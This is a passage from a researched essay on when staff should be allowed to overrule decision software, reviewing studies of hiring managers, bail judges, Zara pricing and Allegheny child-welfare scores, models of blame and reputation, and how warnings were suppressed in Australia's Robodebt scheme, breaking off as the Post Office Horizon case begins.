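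An override log records each attempted override, including any that the rules block. Each entry gives the software's recommendation, what the manager wanted to do instead and why, and what happened over the next hour. The company can then compare disputed cases in which the software's plan went ahead with those in which the manager's did.

Suppose managers object 200 times in each group because they think a dip is temporary. Packing falls behind within the hour in 80 cases under the software's plan and in 30 under the managers' plan. If sorting does no worse under the managers' plan, the managers are probably right about dips, and the engineers know which part of the software to repair.

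However, managers who cannot change the plan may not bother to object, and then the two sets of 200 would not be alike. The company can avoid this by deciding at random whose plan to use only after a manager has filed an objection. It also has to drop any target for fewer overrides, so that managers log all their doubts.

### When a trial needs a way to stop

A bad recommendation in one of these trials might delay some packages, which Amazon can put right, or it might injure someone. The manager who compared the two workers was writing about their skill at a task, but software that ignores differences in strength could also give people work they cannot do safely.

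Amazon has had to weigh output against injuries before. The Senate HELP Committee, which investigated its warehouses, describes Project Soteria, an internal study of the causes of injuries. The study initially recommended changes to time-off policies and to discipline over working speed. Amazon's leaders rejected these recommendations and redirected the project towards raising productivity as far as possible without increasing injuries. A staffing trial should therefore measure injuries as well as packages per hour.

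Measuring injuries is not enough to protect anyone during the trial, because serious ones are rare. If one happens in every 200 shifts, 400 shifts will have two on average. If enforcement doubled that to four, the difference could easily be chance, and the trial would end without anyone knowing that the rate had risen. People on the floor need to be able to immediately stop a move they think is dangerous, without first showing that such moves are dangerous in general. Asking a product manager on Slack worked in Amazon's pilot, but someone has to read the message, and a few minutes may be too long to wait.

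Amazon can still learn from the trial if managers halt enforcement during some shifts. If they halt it in 20 of the 400 shifts, Amazon should still count those 20 in the enforced group. Leaving them out would make the software look better than it is, because managers would probably have halted enforcement in the shifts that were going worst.

Sometimes harm happens too quickly for stopping the whole trial to prevent it. In the Nevada hospital where Adam Hart refused to give fluids to a patient with failing kidneys, a trial that made nurses obey every sepsis alert could have killed her before anyone reviewed the results. Nurses in any such trial would need the right to refuse to act on an alert.

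At Zillow Offers the harm took months to appear, so a rule to stop buying when resale prices fell short would have taken effect only after Zillow had bought thousands of houses. When harm is slow to appear, a company can limit the size of the trial. Zillow could have added its overlay to randomly chosen offers until it had bought 300 houses that way, and waited for some of them to sell. If it had lost $30,000 on each, the test would have cost $9 million. The market might have changed by the time the results came in, but Zillow would have risked far less than the half-billion dollars it expected to write off.

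## Do staff improve decisions when they overrule an algorithm?

Researchers have measured overrides by hiring managers, judges, retail merchants and child-welfare workers. Most of the staff in these studies did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. The clearest exception is the child-welfare workers, whose software was showing them wrong scores because of a technical fault.

### The case for following the formula

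In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book comparing experts' judgments with simple formulas. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells its earliest example. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners in Illinois on 21 facts, such as their age, offence and whether they had held a job, giving one point for each favourable fact. He compared the scores with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men seeking parole. When the score predicted that a man would keep to his parole, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists. When it predicted a violation, it was right 51% of the time, compared with 30% and 51%. The score gave a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

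Later comparisons have mostly had similar results. Recht cites a review from 2000 that covered 136 predictions. Formulas beat experts by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two performed about equally in 48%, and experts were clearly better in under 6%. In a 2006 review of 48 predictions, statistical methods did better in 52% and experts did better in 10%.

Recht argues that experts lose almost by definition under Meehl's rules. Meehl considered questions with only a few possible answers, gave the expert and the formula the same information, and scored both on their average success. In his best-known example, a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. With no other information, the best prediction every Friday is that he will go, which is right 90% of the time. Now suppose someone predicts a night at home on a fraction *d* of Fridays, following hunches that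 have nothing to do with the professor's plans. That person is right

0.9(1 − d) + 0.1d = 0.9 − 0.8d

of the time. If *d* is 0.1, accuracy falls to 82%, even though the person has predicted the correct number of nights at home. The same reasoning applies to any group of people or houses that look alike in the data. A good formula gives the answer that has most often been right for that group, so an expert with the same data can only match it, provided the future resembles the past.

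Meehl then supposed that Glotz had a broken leg. The formula would still predict a trip to the cinema, but anyone who had seen the plaster cast would know the prediction was wrong. A broken leg, in this sense, is a rare fact that is missing from the formula's data and plainly changes the answer. The derelict house next to the one priced at $400,000 is a milder example, because it lowers its neighbour's value but doesn't show by how much.

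But people also mistake weak evidence for decisive evidence. Suppose that on 50 Fridays the formula predicts that Glotz will go to the cinema, and an observer overrules it. On ten of them Glotz has a broken leg and stays at home. On the other 40 he only looks tired, and he goes to the cinema on 36. The observer is right on 14 Fridays and the formula on 36. A ban on overrides would produce 22 more correct predictions overall, but the predictions for the ten broken-leg Fridays would be wrong, and only the observer could have got those right.

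It would be better to allow overrides when staff know an unusual fact that the algorithm doesn't account for, such as a broken leg, and to forbid overrides that result from tiredness. This is possible only if someone records the reason for each override. Meehl similarly accepted that an expert might notice an unusual fact, but he wrote that once the expert had made a definite guess, "we can check up on him actuarially", by which he meant counting how often such guesses come true.

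### Hiring managers, judges and merchants

For *Discretion in Hiring* (2015, revised 2017), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that began giving job applicants an online test. The jobs were low-skilled and similar to call-centre work or data entry. An algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could consider the rating but hire whomever they preferred. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. They had data on 445 managers and about 91,000 people hired after the test was introduced. Their main measure was how long people stayed, because the firms paid for weeks of training and the median worker left after 99 days.

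Managers who made more exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, their hires stayed 6% to 7% less time, or about a week less on a 99-day stay. The test lengthened stays by about 25% on average, but by only about 9% at locations where the exception rate was one standard deviation above average.

The study was observational, and the researchers could not see job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would look like one who had ignored the test. Hoffman and colleagues therefore allowed for the local job market and the mix of applicants. They also compared people hired as exceptions with better-rated applicants whom the same manager passed over and hired in a later month. Greens who had to wait stayed 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows stayed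 12% longer. Greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. In the six firms with data on output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not hire noticeably more productive people, so there was little sign that they were choosing people who worked faster but left sooner.

Bail judges provide a cleaner comparison because the court assigns cases to them more or less at random. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges saw risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant, and they overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases. By law, they could detain a defendant only because of the risk of missing court or committing a new offence before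 trial.

A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends may simply tolerate more risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 15 of them miss court or get arrested. If only 13 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, the judge's choices led to two more people missing court or getting arrested. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. But similar defendants come before lenient and strict judges, so the researchers could use the lenient judges' cases to estimate how the people detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

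Angelova and colleagues found that overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10%, about six judges, did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by picking at random which recommendations to override. These shares depend heavily on estimates of how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Under the most and least favourable assumptions about them, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm ranges from 0% to 98%. But several other estimation methods gave similar results to the main estimates, and the 90% figure also appears in the version of the paper that the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025.

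*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a randomised experiment at a chain that sells replacement car parts. The chain's software flagged slow-selling products for removal from stores, and its merchants could decide to keep them. For each of 4,397 products, the company followed the software in about 15% of stores, chosen at random, and the merchants in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

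The merchants nonetheless raised profitability for products in their growth stage, and lost money only on mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that software has little data on new products. A part for a recent car model sells slowly because few of those cars are old enough to need repairs, but a merchant knows that more soon will be. Banning all overrides would have raised the company's average profit, but the company would have dropped some of its most promising parts.

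Zara's clearance sales resemble Zillow's business more closely, since the staff were setting prices. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied the fashion chain's software for recommending end-of-season price cuts. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, it raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara then introduced it elsewhere and let managers overrule it, expecting them to follow it because their bonuses depended on revenue. In the winter sales of 2010, managers followed 61.0% of its recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops, and 46.4% where a franchise did.

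Most of the overrides were price cuts that the software had not recommended. Before the software arrived, managers calculated how many weeks the remaining stock would last and cut the price if the stock would outlast the sale. The software instead maximised revenue, which can mean leaving some clothes unsold. Each extra week of stock still made managers about one percentage point more likely to override the recommendation. They were mostly applying their old rule and had not found an error in the software.

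The researchers studied why managers overrode the software, but did not measure the cost of each override. Countries where managers followed it more closely earned more during the sales, but managers may have intervened more where sales were already going badly. The pilot shows that Zara's software was good, but not how much revenue managers later lost by ignoring it.

### Child-welfare workers who saw the wrong scores

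*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines an algorithm that broke down, a problem that none of the studies above reports. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that searches public records on the family and produces a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool predicts a high enough risk that a child will be removed from home, the screen labels the investigation mandatory, and a worker who wants to close the case needs a supervisor's approval.

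The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool could treat a family with a history of child-welfare cases as if it had none. Most scores were still close to correct, but some were far off. The researchers recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports, all from before 2018, and checked what the workers had done.

A family's "true" score is the one the tool would have produced with the right inputs. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher than the displayed one, and about 30% of the others. They investigated families who should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score was displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. They investigated 66% of all families with the label, but only 57% of those who had it by mistake. They were worse at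 spotting scores that were too high but below the top band.

The workers followed the tool in part and still caught many of its mistakes. After it arrived, they investigated about 45% of reports, the same share as before, but the share for the highest-risk families rose from 58% to 71%. This rise matters because workers who ignored the tool completely would also have caught many of its mistakes, since the families with falsely low scores did have more worrying histories.

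The Allegheny County study is the most direct evidence on whether staff can catch a system error. A fault that the workers did not know about determined which scores were wrong, so the researchers could identify those scores afterwards without relying on the workers' opinions. In the bail study, judges could disagree with the algorithm for many reasons, and the researchers assessed all the overrides together. An organisation that forbids overrides risks such a fault occurring without anybody else noticing it in time.

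A corrected score is still only a prediction, but the decisions of investigators who visited the families give some further support to the workers' choices. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those with falsely low scores, compared with 15% of the rest. But investigators can be mistaken too, and they did not visit the families whose reports the workers closed.

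De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they could still open the county's own records, which contained the correct history. They had also learned to do the job without a score. Workers who joined later might rely on the score more, and the study can't show whether they would have caught as many errors.

Nothing in the study suggests that the workers realised the tool was broken. They saw only the score, not the inputs behind it, so each wrong score could look like an isolated case. They protected many families in the cases they handled but did not fix the system. Someone who reviewed a few dozen of the low-scoring reports that workers chose to investigate might have found the false zeros fairly quickly.

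Staff elsewhere have largely accepted a big change in a tool's output. In June 2017 the software that US immigration officers used when deciding whether to detain people stopped recommending release. Officers overrode its recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before, even though it now made many more of them. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who wanted to release someone. The agency had changed the software deliberately, so officers may have taken the new recommendations as instructions.

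### What separates good overrides from bad ones

The bail judges who beat the algorithm had similar experience and politics to their colleagues, and overrode the algorithm about as often and for defendants with similar scores, though they were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference Angelova and colleagues found was in how the judges used private information, meaning facts available to them but not to the algorithm. In a survey, those who beat the algorithm gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the others gave more weight to characteristics such as race.

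The weaker judges also reacted to events with little bearing on the case before them. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk people, which did not reduce misconduct. They had private information too, but it made their decisions less consistent.

A court or company therefore can't use seniority to decide who should have discretion. It has to use people's records, and it needs many decisions from each person. The average judge in the study handled about 610 cases. If around 500 of those defendants go free and 16% of them miss court or get arrested, the judge's rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points from chance alone. The average harm from overrides was 2.4 points, only one and a half times that error, so a skilled judge and a lucky one can have similar records even after 600 cases.

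Staff also gain little from information they lack the time to act on. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied room prices at nine hotels that received recommendations from an outside software company. They estimate that managers had very precise information about the right price but seldom used it. Managers changed the price of a given room about once a month, while the software updated its recommendation four times as often. The managers' decisions reduced the losses from wrong prices by only 1% to 2% compared with never changing prices. Letting the software set every price would have reduced them by 4% to 36%.

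These figures come from a statistical model of the hotels' decisions, not from a trial in which hotels let the software set prices. About 80% of the estimated gain comes from changing prices more often, so the software's main advantage was that it could update prices when managers were too busy to do so. Based on the model, the software company also appears to have exaggerated its recommended changes by about 20% to prompt managers to act. A manager who adjusted a price by less than the software recommended could therefore have been making a sensible correction.

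Feedback can help staff learn which of their overrides work. The hiring managers seldom got any, because they did not usually supervise the people they hired. Bail judges can learn that someone they released was arrested, but they never learn whether someone they detained would have stayed out of trouble.

In 2011 Zara began showing managers the revenue measure that the software was maximising, which made no clear difference. In 2012 it added each manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year. The share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers in countries where Zara owned the shops. The increase was largest among managers who had followed the software least. Because Zara made the change everywhere at once, something else could have affected the franchises at the same time. Still, managers followed the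 software more without being ordered to. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca advise helping managers to understand such a tool instead of forcing them to follow it.

Feedback can also mislead people. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is still more accurate than the person rejecting it. A pricing analyst who remembers one absurd valuation may start changing good ones. Researchers have found that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they have some control over it. Banning overrides to stop staff from ignoring the software may therefore make them like it less, although they will find it harder to express their dislike.

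Staff sometimes overrule an algorithm for reasons unrelated to accuracy. UNSW Business School's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment in which 242 experienced managers rated a hypothetical employee with help from an algorithm. About 60% used its rating when it was high, but only 42% did when it was low. The managers who rejected low ratings were worried about their relationship with the employee and did not particularly think the algorithm was wrong. Letting managers adjust the final score made no difference, but 63% used the low rating when they could change how much weight the algorithm gave to different kinds of customer feedback. The experiment measured only whether managers used the algorithm, so it doesn't show whether their ratings became more accurate.

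Pressure to follow an algorithm doesn't necessarily improve decisions either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to their usual practice afterwards. Misconduct before trial hardly changed.

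Understanding an algorithm does not always help staff make better overrides. In *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, Brown reports a study at Tapestry, the company that owns Coach and Kate Spade, where employees decide how many items to send to each store. For half of their decisions, they saw recommendations from a simple average of the previous three weeks' sales, and for the other half, from a machine-learning model that was much harder to follow. They overruled the simple average more often because they could easily think of a story about why it was wrong. When the two models performed about equally well, these overrides led to more empty shelves and lower revenue. The employees also knew that colleagues had helped to develop the machine-learning model, which gave them another reason to trust it.

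The Tapestry employees had explanations for why the algorithm might be wrong, while the Allegheny workers had the family's records. An organisation that wants useful overrides should probably ask staff for a checkable fact that the software lacks, such as "The house next door is derelict". A general objection like "The model doesn't understand this neighbourhood" might be true, but it would fit almost any house.

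Staff can add more when a case differs from those the algorithm learned from, as the merchants did with new car parts. But staff's experience can go out of date, just as training data can. Zara's managers relied on a rule that predated the software. Zillow's analysts had likewise helped set the offers that were too low in early 2021.

The tools in these studies are also fairly old. The field data run from the late 2000s to early 2020, and the bail scores added up points for facts such as previous convictions. As Recht points out, large language models can now process detailed health records that a formula in Meehl's time could not have used. A pricing system that analyses photographs might detect the derelict house without help from staff. Staff may therefore find fewer important facts that newer software has missed, which would strengthen the case for following it under normal conditions,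 though it could still go wrong if a database sent it false zeros.

### Ordinary months and months with a fault

Suppose analysts at a house-buying company override its software too often, and this costs an average of $500 per house when the software is working. Then a fault makes the software price every house 5% too high, or $20,000 on a $400,000 house. The analysts catch most of the error and save the company $15,000 per house. If *q* is the share of houses it buys while the fault lasts, the average benefit of allowing overrides is

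15,000q − 500(1 − q)

dollars per house. This is positive if *q* is more than 500/15,500, or about one house in 31.

If the company studied its overrides over two years with no fault, it would find that they lost $500 per house. With enough houses, it could be very sure of that number. But it would learn nothing about the $15,000, because the analysts earn that only when there is a fault.

The bail study measured how judges performed against a working algorithm in fairly normal years. Its data end in March 2020, when the pandemic interrupted the interviews the algorithm relied on and the city stopped using it. The results therefore can't show how the same judges would have done if the algorithm had kept producing scores after conditions changed.

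Overrides can also be worth a lot during a fault and still lose money overall. If the fault affects only 1% of the houses, overrides lose an average of $345 per house. A company that had to choose one permanent rule would then do better to forbid them.

However, a fault that raises the prices an iBuyer offers also raises the number of houses it buys. If the company buys five times as many houses in a month with the fault, the losses analysts prevent in that month are enough to offset the losses from their mistakes in 150 other months. Letting analysts overrule the software therefore breaks even if the fault occurs about once every twelve and a half years. Few companies have used the same pricing software for long enough to know whether theirs goes wrong more often than that.

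The company could estimate the $15,000 without waiting for a real fault. It could give its analysts the pre-sale details of 100 houses that have since sold, raise 20 of the software's prices by 5%, and see which prices the analysts change. If they lowered the 20 altered prices no more often than the other 80, the company would have good evidence that they would miss a real fault of that size. A child-welfare agency could run the same exercise on old cases, though it could not ethically show its workers false scores for current cases.

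## Why warnings from staff do not reach the people who decide

An analyst who spots a fault in pricing software can correct the prices of the houses he reviews, but the fault remains until someone with the authority to change the software learns of it and acts. The analyst may never report it, a manager may not pass the warning on, or the person in charge may reject it. At Zillow Offers, for example, analysts complained to the machine-learning team, which told them the numbers were correct.

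An outsider can't tell whether staff never gave a warning or a manager overruled it, because the software keeps running unchanged in both cases. An anonymous hotline might help an analyst who is afraid to speak, but it does not stop a director who has heard the warning and wants to carry on.

### Why staff keep quiet

Morrison and Milliken argue in *Organizational silence* (2000) that employees in many organisations commonly withhold information about possible problems. Staff do this when they believe speaking up is dangerous or pointless.

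In *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter account for general readers, Morrison and Milliken say that managers, like other people, dislike criticism and find it less credible when it comes from subordinates. Some managers also assume that staff object out of self-interest, or that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation. These managers rarely ask for criticism and show annoyance when they get it. Their staff talk to each other and conclude, sometimes on poor evidence, that objecting is a mistake. For example, they may blame a colleague's missed promotion on an objection that had nothing to do with the decision.

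The managers then hear few complaints and may take this as agreement. Software makes this mistake easier to make, because a manager can see on a screen that analysts accepted 98% of the software's prices.

Morrison and Milliken expect more silence in organisations with many layers of management and in those that focus on control and low costs. Each extra layer makes a warning less likely to reach the top, even if nobody is especially timid. If a warning has to pass through four managers, each with a 70% chance of passing it on, it reaches the top only 24% of the time.

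Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 people who worked full time while studying for a business degree. Of these, 34 had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Interviewees' reasons for staying silent included fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer (30%), fear of damaging relationships they needed to do their work (27.5%), the belief that speaking up would change nothing (25%), and fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion (22.5%). A promise not to punish anyone would therefore leave many of these reasons in place.

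Twenty-six of the 34 said that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. So a whole department can know about a problem without a senior manager hearing of it.

The study is small, and its participants came from one university. The 85% includes anyone who had ever kept quiet, so it doesn't show how often they did so or how much their employers lost. None of the questions were about algorithms, which can give staff further reasons to hide what they think.

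### When following the software is safer

An employee may get more blame for a mistake made by overriding software than for an equally bad one made by following it. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) analyse how this affects decisions.

One of their examples is a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. Suppose the harm of detaining someone who would have caused no trouble is 1, and the harm of releasing someone who goes on to offend is 4. If the probability of an offence is *p*, the average harm is 4*p* from release and 1 − *p* from detention. The judge should release the defendant if *p* is below 1/5, or 20%.

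Now suppose that software recommends detention, and the judge expects extra blame worth 5 if they release the defendant anyway and an offence follows. The judge's expected loss from release is now 9*p*, so the judge releases only defendants whose risk is below 10%. A defendant whose risk the judge puts at 15%, after taking the recommendation into account, should go free but stays in jail.

In general, if needless caution costs *a*, a risk that goes wrong costs *b*, and the extra blame is Δ, the highest risk the judge will accept falls from

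a / (a + b)

to

a / (a + b + Δ)

The recommendation may still contain useful information, but the judge also has information that the software lacks. As the blame increases, the judge's own information affects the decision less. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that decisions never improve as the blame grows, and that in some settings people would do better with no recommendation.

In this version, the judge faces the extra penalty only after a mistake. Another version in the paper penalises every departure from the recommendation, right or wrong. That is closer to the target at naviHealth, where extra days counted against a case manager's allowance whether or not the patient needed them. If the penalty for each departure is more than 1 in the bail example, the judge will detain people who are certain to cause no trouble.

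These results depend on the assumption that the employee and the organisation otherwise want the same thing. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that if they don't, pressure to follow the software may improve decisions. Zara's managers cut prices to clear stock although the company wanted revenue, so a penalty for unexplained price cuts could have helped.

### When overriding looks like skill

Staff can also have a reason to override software too often. In *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, Weitzner (2024) considers workers who want their manager to think they are skilled. Skilled workers predict better than the software, and unskilled workers predict worse, but only the workers know whether they are skilled. The manager sees the software's prediction, the worker's prediction and what happens.

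The company would like unskilled workers to follow the software and skilled workers to rely on their own judgment. But if they all did this, only skilled workers would override the software, so a single override would prove that a worker was skilled. Unskilled workers would then start overriding it too. Weitzner shows that they end up doing so some of the time, just often enough that an override no longer proves that a worker is skilled.

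In his numerical example, the software is right 60% of the time, skilled workers 62% and unskilled workers 55%. Half the workers are skilled. If everyone did what was best for the company, predictions would be right 61% of the time. But unskilled workers who disagree with the software follow it in only about 1.5% of cases, so accuracy falls to 58.5%, below the 60% the company would get from the software alone.

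On the same numbers, a manager might reasonably stop listening. Skilled workers are right in about 52% of their overrides and unskilled workers in about 45%. The manager can't tell the two groups apart, and the average override is right about 48% of the time. Ignoring every override would therefore improve accuracy, though it would also mean ignoring the skilled workers, who know better than the software.

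Which problem an organisation has depends partly on what its managers review. Fear of blame is likely to matter most where they examine overrides that went wrong but never notice needless caution. In bail decisions, for example, nobody learns how a detained defendant would have behaved. Similarly, a doctor risks less by ordering an unnecessary test than by skipping one the software recommended.

Workers have more reason to show off when managers compare their answers with the software's and are unsure how skilled the workers are. Weitzner gives the example of an employee who forecasts a company's cash flow. The decisions have to be important. They also have to be fairly rare, because a manager who sees hundreds of results can soon tell who is skilled. A secure wage that did not depend on performance would remove the incentive to show off, but it might also attract less skilled workers.

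Both models describe what could happen if people respond sensibly to incentives, but they do not measure how often it happens. Weitzner says his model is consistent with the finding that 90% of bail judges did worse than an algorithm, but accepts that some of those judges may simply have made mistakes.

### How Robodebt created false debts

Two public inquiries have examined what happened to warnings about software, one into the Australian government's Robodebt scheme and the other into the UK Post Office's Horizon system. Robodebt divided people's income by a number of fortnights, and Horizon kept branch accounts. Neither used machine learning, so staff did not have to understand a complicated model to object, and many of those who objected were right.

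Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*, an account of its later conduct inquiries. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through Centrelink, compared the income that people had reported with annual figures from the tax office. If the two differed, it asked the person to explain. When someone did not reply, or could not supply details the system accepted, the department spread their income evenly over the period to calculate what they should have received.

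Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, or A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job, earns nothing in the second half and correctly claims benefits. Averaging spreads her income evenly over 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, so she appears to have been working while she was unemployed.

Under simplified rules, her benefit would be A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. She would be entitled to only A$50 on an income of A$1,000. The system therefore calculates that she was overpaid by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in all, although she owes nothing. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, bringing the debt to A$6,435.

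Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns A$1,000 every fortnight. Before Robodebt, the department seldom used it, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement or other evidence that the average was realistic. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the average, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, which the campaign group Self Employed Australia compiled from the inquiry's report, gives a figure of 866,857 possible overpayments for the first three years covered.

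The department had evidence that the method was inaccurate before the scheme started. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes a 2014 analysis in which just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand. In a pilot in May and June 2015, about 60% of people did not respond to the department. If the same share did not respond in the full scheme, averaging would probably produce inaccurate debts in 60% of cases.

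The department later told the public that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt. Critics called this a 20% error rate, but the real rate could have been much higher, because the 80% would include any debt based on averaging for someone who never answered.

### Legal advice that did not reach Cabinet

The earliest warnings came from the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy. In 2014 one of its lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required the government to assess income fortnight by fortnight. That November an acting director at the department called the proposal "flawed" for the same reason (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). In January 2015 another senior official strongly advised against it.

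The department sent its objections to Human Services. Mark Withnell, a general manager there, forwarded them to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". He then removed the references to averaging and to the need for new legislation from a draft briefing for the minister.

The version that the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed in February said new legislation was necessary, but a reader could easily miss that averaging was the reason. By March, the proposal that went to a Cabinet committee did not mention averaging and stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed". The Royal Commission found that Morrison should have asked why the advice about legislation had changed.

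It also concluded that Withnell had deliberately acted to mislead Cabinet. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission decided against referring him for prosecution because there would still be reasonable doubt about how far he was involved and what he was thinking (*Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report*, 2026).

Here staff had given a clear written warning, and officials failed to pass it on. Leaving one word, "averaging", out of a document that busy ministers would read was enough to keep the legal advice from them.

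The pilot results seem to have been stopped in a similar way. Staff drafted a briefing for the head of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell, but according to a November 2015 email, Withnell had decided it was "not progressing to the Secretary". The Royal Commission thought Campbell might have heard the results in person and preferred not to have them in writing, in which case the warning reached her and she rejected it. Alternatively, officials might have kept the results from her because they were afraid to give her bad news, a fear that one of them described in his evidence.

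### What happened to Colleen Taylor's warnings

Colleen Taylor was a compliance officer in Queensland who checked people's records for overpayments. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and an internal help desk that the new process did not give staff the information they needed to calculate debts. She wrote that "we are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists". She then took her concerns to an assistant director and a director.

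In January 2017 another Centrelink worker went to a journalist. According to a summary of that worker's complaints, staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that people or their employers had already provided. If so, staff were forced to defer to the system. An officer could have payslips on file showing that a woman had stopped work in December and still have to leave the false debt in place.

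The minister for human services, Alan Tudge, dictated a response less than 15 minutes after hearing about the complaint. It did not address incorrect debts. The department said in a media statement that the worker's claims were incorrect, but it later added a manual check. The Royal Commission took the check as a tacit admission that some of the concerns were valid.

On January 25, Campbell assured staff by email that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. Taylor thought Campbell must have been misled, and wrote to tell her that there had been "a very dramatic change" over the past 18 months and that Centrelink was effectively stealing from the people it served. (The Attorney-General's Department dates Taylor's email to the same day as Campbell's, while Macdonald and The Northern Daily Leader put it in February.)

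But the Royal Commission concluded that Campbell had known about the averaging since early 2015 and that the proposal to Cabinet was misleading, which she also knew. Campbell said her failure to correct it was an oversight. If the Commission is right, Taylor had misjudged the problem, because she was trying to get information to someone who already had most of it.

The Commission found that Campbell failed to engage with the concerns of either Taylor or the other worker. The Canberra Times reports that senior officials met Taylor and told her they were considering her suggestions, but she retired in July 2017. A later public-service inquiry found that Campbell had breached the code of conduct 12 times, including in her response to the complaints, according to The New Daily (2024).

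Taylor's warnings also conflicted with the department's measures of success, which were the number of reviews completed and the expected savings. Throughout 2016, managers told the minister that both were going well and left out their staff's concerns. A false debt counted as a saving until someone overturned it, so the fault Taylor reported made the scheme look more successful.

### Silence near the top

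The theory of organisational silence only partly fits Robodebt. Taylor and officials at the Department of Social Services spoke up repeatedly. Some other public servants told the Commission they had felt silenced, but several of the most damaging silences involved senior people.

A manager who expects bad news can prevent a warning by stopping the work that would produce it. In January 2017, while Campbell was away, the acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice about averaging. The Commission found that Campbell told officials to stop working on his request because she was worried that the Ombudsman, who was investigating the scheme, might learn that it was unlawful. It also inferred that the department's chief lawyer did not recommend independent advice because she knew her superiors did not want it.

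The Department of Social Services did not give the Ombudsman its 2014 legal advice when he first asked for information. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Serena Wilson, a former deputy head of the department, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman or tried to, partly by leaving out that advice. Outside scrutiny therefore failed, as the advice to Cabinet had, because it depended on documents from the people under investigation.

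The public evidence may understate how many junior staff stayed silent, because an inquiry can recover an email that a director ignored but not a worry that an officer never wrote down. Robodebt is therefore poor evidence of how many staff said nothing, though it is good evidence that warnings can fail after staff give them.

The two formal models explain little of what happened. McLaughlin and Spiess consider people who can depart from a recommendation, though doing so has a downside for them. Centrelink's officers, according to the account given to the journalist, were not allowed to check the results. The Commission's findings contain no sign that officers challenged debts to look clever. The models are more useful for workplaces where staff have a real choice.

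Robodebt ended after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not by itself prove that someone had been overpaid. The lawyer at Social Services had written much the same five years earlier. The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. Several people the department had pursued for debts had killed themselves.

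The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that managers consult frontline staff when designing new programmes and have a process for reviewing and answering their feedback. Taylor had received answers, but none of them dealt with the evidence.

### Horizon and the missing money

In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system built by a Fujitsu subsidiary. It recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the branch had less, Horizon showed a shortfall.

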